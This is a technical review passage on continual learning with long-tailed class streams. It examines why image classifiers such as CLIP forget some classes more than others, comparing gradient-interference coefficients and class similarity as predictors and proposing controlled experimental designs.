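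Without any training on the stream, CLIP beats every network trained from scratch. Training it on the stream can easily make it worse, and at an imbalance factor of 100 it ends up below its starting point even with distillation. The full method adds descriptions written by a language model, with more for tail classes that are easily confused with others. On CIFAR-100, it gains only 1.9 points over unmodified CLIP at the higher imbalance, compared with 9.9 at the lower one.

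The gap between tail classes and the average is small in these networks. When Wang and colleagues trained on all of long-tailed ImageNet-R at once, CLIP without fine-tuning scored 68.2% overall and 66.7% on tail classes. Tuning an adapter lowered these scores to 65.2% and 62.4%, while the language descriptions raised them to 73.5% and 71.5%. In the streams, using a larger version of CLIP raised the full method's score from 72.1% to 85.0%. This gain was much larger than the full method's 7-point lead over the best competing method on the smaller network.

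*LIFT+* (2025) reports that heavy fine-tuning distorts performance on tail classes, and recommends changing only a small part of the network. But the damage is not inevitable. Molahasani and colleagues reached 73.4% accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100 by fine-tuning all of CLIP, compared with 64.5% when they left it unchanged. Training on head classes and then tail classes raised this to 79.2%. That system also used replay, distillation, a balanced loss and test-time logit correction, so the staged training may account for only part of the gain.

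Recent gains on tail classes are smaller among methods that start from pre-trained networks. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports improvements of 0.9 to 2.9 points on three large fixed datasets.

Pre-training partly removes the rarity that these benchmarks are meant to create. A fire extinguisher may have five pictures in the stream and thousands in the pre-training data. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) therefore does not count gains from pre-training as long-tail learning, which it defines as transferring knowledge from head classes to tail classes. The source of the knowledge hardly matters to the robot's owner unless a class, such as an unusual spare part, is also rare in the pre-training data. Benchmarks that create rare classes by hiding pictures of common objects do not test this case.

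### Class size without a rate of return

Five fire extinguishers seen in one afternoon and five seen over five months would give the same class size, but only the second case would let the network refresh what it had learned. None of these benchmarks can measure that benefit, or how long a tail class can be absent before the network forgets it, because their classes never return.

Data from eye clinics come closer to the missing case, because the same diagnoses return in different proportions. In *Learning When to Recur*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on data from one institution after another. Screening centres see mostly healthy eyes, while referral hospitals see many rare diseases. But the cameras and patients also change between institutions, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes.

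A cleaner experiment would keep the same pictures for every class and divide those of some tail classes among several experiences. The outcome is already known for plain ridge regression on frozen features, because its sums contain the same pictures either way. Kettles seen in fifty experiences and umbrellas seen in two would get the weights they would have had if all the pictures had arrived together. The result could differ for a network that keeps training its features, so the experiment would be worth running there.

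## Unequal forgetting that frequency does not explain

A network can forget some classes far more than others even when all of them appear equally often. This is clearest in a class-incremental stream with balanced replay. By the end of the second experience, the classes from the first have each appeared once, at the same time, with equal numbers of pictures and equal space in the buffer. Any real difference in how much the network forgets them must therefore have a cause other than frequency, quantity or recency.

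### The gap between classes

Tamajo and colleagues measured these differences in 1,200 experiences sampled from streams of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They varied the order of the classes, the share of the dataset's classes that arrived together (10%, 20% or 50%) and the share of each class's images that the buffer kept (8%, 20% or 40%). They measured forgetting relative to a class's initial accuracy, so a value of 1 means complete forgetting.

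| Average gap in forgetting | CIFAR-100, second experience | CIFAR-100, third | Tiny ImageNet, second | Tiny ImageNet, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most forgotten class minus least forgotten class | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| More forgotten half minus less forgotten half | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

For two classes that both started at 80% accuracy, a gap of 0.59 is a difference of 47 percentage points. In 12% of the experiences, the least forgotten class had improved slightly. Larger buffers narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the second experience on CIFAR-100, with ten classes arriving at a time, the gap between the most and least forgotten classes was 0.62 with 40 buffered images per class and 0.35 with 200.

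Some of the gap is noise, because Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class. Suppose a network initially recognises 30 of the 50 in every class, and each of those 30 has the same two-in-three chance of remaining correct. Chance alone would then separate the two halves by about 0.14. Removing this much noise would lower a measured gap of 0.28 only to about 0.24, because independent sources of variation don't simply add up. The gap between the extremes tends to widen as the number of classes grows, which may be why it is larger in the third experience while the gap between the halves hardly changes.

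### Similarity to the new classes

An earlier explanation is that networks forget the classes that most resemble the new ones. In *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that knows "male" and "dog" and then learns "female". They expect it to forget "male" more easily than "dog", because "male" and "female" are similar and their features interfere.

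They trained networks on fifty CIFAR-100 classes and then on the other fifty in groups of ten, five or two, with 20 stored pictures per class. To measure similarity, they took the network trained on only the first fifty classes, showed it pictures of the later classes, and averaged the logit it gave each old class. The correlation between this average and forgetting was 0.6, so similarity could account for roughly a third of the variation in forgetting.

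Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the interference. For each new class, they selected the most similar tenth of the old classes and added a loss that pushed the new class's features away from theirs. With groups of five classes, this raised the average incremental accuracy of LUCIR from 60.4% to 62.2%. The gain was larger with 5 stored pictures per class (3.6 points) than with 40 (0.8 points). Pushing new classes away from random old classes, or from the least similar ones, lowered accuracy.

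That comparison is better evidence for a causal role than the correlation, because it changes the features and measures the effect. But the results are averaged over all classes, so they do not show whether the most forgotten classes gained the most.

### Three kinds of interference

Tamajo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training steps themselves. A replay learner has only a few stored pictures of each old class, but researchers can keep the full set and check what it would have taught the network. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on all the original training pictures of class c. The interference of another gradient v with that class is

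Interf_c(v) = −(v · g_c) / ‖g_c‖

The interference is positive when v points against g_c, so a small gradient descent step that uses v as the gradient raises the loss on class c. For example, if g_c is (3, 4) and v is (−1, −2), the interference is 11/5 = 2.2.

From an upper bound on how one training step changes a class's loss, they derived three coefficients. Each adds up interference over the training steps t of one experience:

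SIC_c = α p_c Σₜ Interf_c(b_c)

CIC_c = Σ_{y≠c} α p_y Σₜ Interf_c(b_y)

NIC_c = (1 − α) Σₜ Interf_c(g_new)

Here b_c is the gradient on class c's stored pictures minus g_c, and g_new is the gradient on the new pictures. The share of each batch that comes from the buffer is α (one half in these experiments), and class c's share of the buffer is p_c.

The self-induced bias interference coefficient (SIC) measures how misleading class c's own stored pictures are. If all the stored fire extinguishers hang on white walls, training on them may not help the network much to recognise one on a brick wall. The cross-class bias interference coefficient (CIC) measures the harm to class c from unrepresentative stored pictures of other old classes. The new-dataset interference coefficient (NIC) measures how strongly the new pictures push against class c's output weights.

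The full calculation would take too much computation, so Tamajo and colleagues used only the gradients of the output layer, measured at the start of training and after each epoch. For NIC, they used only the weights that produce the logit of class c, which predicted forgetting better than the whole layer did.

### How well the coefficients predict forgetting

The next table gives the Spearman rank correlation, across classes, between each measure and forgetting at the end of the experience. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the classes identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

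| Average rank correlation with forgetting | CIFAR-100, second experience | CIFAR-100, third | Tiny ImageNet, second | Tiny ImageNet, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| NIC | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| CIC | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| All three in a linear model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Similarity before training | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

SIC is the best single predictor of forgetting throughout, and much of what NIC predicts overlaps with it. On Tiny ImageNet, the correlation of NIC with forgetting falls to between 0.13 and 0.20 after controlling for the other two coefficients, while that of SIC stays around 0.55. CIC is a weak predictor, but on Tiny ImageNet it adds information that the other two do not. The linear model also predicts each class's forgetting in experiences that were not used to fit it, with an average error of 0.06 to 0.10.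 The correlations also confirm that the differences between classes are more than noise in the test set.

Similarity does much worse in the third experience, with an average correlation of only about 0.25 on Tiny ImageNet. Tamajo and colleagues conclude that similarity has limited explanatory power because it leaves out both the stored pictures and everything that happens during training.

The comparison is somewhat biased against similarity as a predictor, though. Forgetting in the third experience is measured from when the network first learned the class, so for the oldest classes it includes forgetting that happened during the second experience. Similarity to the newest classes cannot predict that earlier forgetting. Average logits may also be a poor measure of similarity by then, because networks tend to give recently learned classes higher logits whatever the picture shows.

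SIC has the opposite advantage. If the network has memorised the stored pictures of a class, the gradient on them is nearly zero, so b_c is close to −g_c and the class's interference is close to ‖g_c‖, the length of the gradient on the original pictures. This length is usually large when the network does badly on those pictures. SIC may partly measure forgetting that has already happened, which would make a high correlation with final forgetting unsurprising. SIC still gives an early warning, since the first quarter of the measurements predicts the ranking almost as well as all of them. But a replay learner could not calculate SIC, because it no longer has the original pictures.

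Tamajo and colleagues state that predictive performance alone does not establish causality, and they call the coefficients a plausible account of the mechanism. In a more controlled test, they repeated each of 24 experiences 19 times with different new classes, keeping the stored pictures, starting weights and random seed the same. A class tended to have a higher SIC in the runs where its NIC was higher, with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.76.

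This shows that the choice of new classes affects how misleading the same stored pictures are. It does not prove that NIC causes the change, because different new classes could affect both coefficients separately. One could test SIC directly by replacing the stored pictures of a badly forgotten class with an equal number of more representative ones and checking whether the network forgot that class less.

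### Classes that never meet

Unequal frequencies also affect which classes the network can compare. Without replay, a network learns to separate two classes only when both appear in the same experience, so accuracy in SCoLe depended on the share of possible class pairs that Lesort and colleagues allowed.

Removing pairs can also change the class frequencies. Keeping 9 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes at random gives each class about an 11% chance of losing all its pairs and disappearing from the stream. A cleaner version would arrange the ten classes in a ring and pair each only with its two neighbours. Every class would then be as frequent as in the full stream but would be paired with two others instead of nine.

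In an ordinary stream, rare classes appear with fewer different partners because they appear less often. The table gives the expected number of different partners for one class out of a hundred, assuming the other classes are all equally likely to appear with it.

| Appearances of the class | Partners met, two classes per experience | Partners met, ten classes per experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
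| 10 | 10 | 61 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 |

When frequencies are unequal, a rare class also shares its experiences mostly with common classes. If appearances are independent, a class with a frequency of 0.01 shares an experience with a class of frequency 0.5 about once in 200 experiences, but with another class of frequency 0.01 only once in 10,000. The robot could see plenty of cups alongside fire extinguishers but never a fire extinguisher and a rare red vase in the same experience.

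The same problem affects the experiments in which all classes were equally frequent. Lesort and colleagues lowered the frequency of each class by adding more classes while keeping two per experience. With twenty classes, nearly all of the 190 possible pairs occur at least once in 1,000 experiences, but with a hundred classes, about 82% of the 4,950 pairs never occur. The lower accuracy at low frequencies could therefore be partly due to classes that never appeared together in training, rather than to forgetting alone.

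The network's mistakes could help distinguish the two causes. If it mostly confuses fire extinguishers with classes that never appeared in the same experience, even after adjusting for how many such classes there are, missing comparisons are the more likely cause.

### When the measure of forgetting misleads

A class that the network never learned well has little accuracy to lose. For example, accuracy on cups might fall from 80% to 60%, while accuracy on fire extinguishers never rises above 10% and then falls to 1%.

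| | Cups | Fire extinguishers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 80% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 60% | 1% |
| Drop in percentage points | 20 | 9 |
| Drop divided by highest accuracy | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The network has lost nearly all its accuracy on fire extinguishers, yet it seems to retain them better than cups when forgetting is measured in percentage points. A class whose accuracy peaks at 10% cannot lose more than 10 points, so comparing rare and frequent classes on this measure could even suggest that rarity protects against forgetting.

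Dividing the drop in accuracy by the earlier accuracy, as Tamajo and colleagues do, reverses the order. But this ratio is unreliable for classes that start with low accuracy. With 50 test pictures, 10% accuracy means five correct answers. Forgetting is then 0.4 if the network later gets three right and −0.4 if it gets seven right. If the network starts with none right, the ratio is undefined. This is less of a problem in Tamajo and colleagues' experiments, where every class arrives with its full training set, than it would be in a stream with very rare classes.

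Both measures also count some losses that are not forgetting. Suppose the network recognises 90% of fire extinguishers when the only other classes are cups and plates. It then learns red vases, and its accuracy on fire extinguishers falls to 55%. If shuffled training on all four classes would reach only 75%, then 15 of the 35 points lost come from the harder choice and 20 from learning the classes in sequence. The harder choice lowers accuracy most for old classes that resemble the new ones, so similarity could correlate with measured forgetting even in a network that forgot nothing.

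It is therefore safer to report each class's highest accuracy, its final accuracy and its accuracy after shuffled training on the same classes.

### Controls for a study of frequency

To find out how much frequency matters, an experiment would have to give the same classes different frequencies. Random assignment, which Lesort and colleagues used, removes the link between frequency and difficulty on average, but not necessarily in a few runs. If a third of the classes are frequent, a third intermediate and a third rare, a given class has a one-in-nine chance of staying in the same third for all three runs. Rotating the classes through the three frequencies prevents this. In the following design, each group of classes has each frequency exactly once over three streams of 500 experiences each.

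| Appearances of each class | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Group B | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| Group C | 2 | 50 | 10 |

Averaging each class over its three runs shows how hard that class is, and averaging all classes that appear the same number of times shows the effect of frequency. The spread within each set of averages would indicate how much of the variation difficulty and frequency each explain.

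Each class should also have the same total number of examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so a class could appear 50 times with 10 pictures each time, 10 times with 50, or twice with 250. But a class with 250 pictures would dominate its experience, so a second set of runs could use 10 pictures per appearance for every class and let the totals vary. If frequent classes did better in both sets, neither the totals nor the number of pictures per appearance could explain the result alone.

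Time since the last appearance needs a control too. One could stop presenting each class at a planned point and test it exactly 20 experiences later, with the same other classes in between. This would be more practical than waiting for equal gaps to occur by chance, because a class with a frequency of 0.1 has only about a 0.5% chance of being absent for 50 experiences in a row.

The number of partners is harder to match. With about four classes per experience, a class that appears twice can share an experience with at most six others. A class that appears 50 times would share one with about 78 of the other 99 if all were equally likely. For a fair comparison, the generator would have to limit each frequent class to six partners as well.
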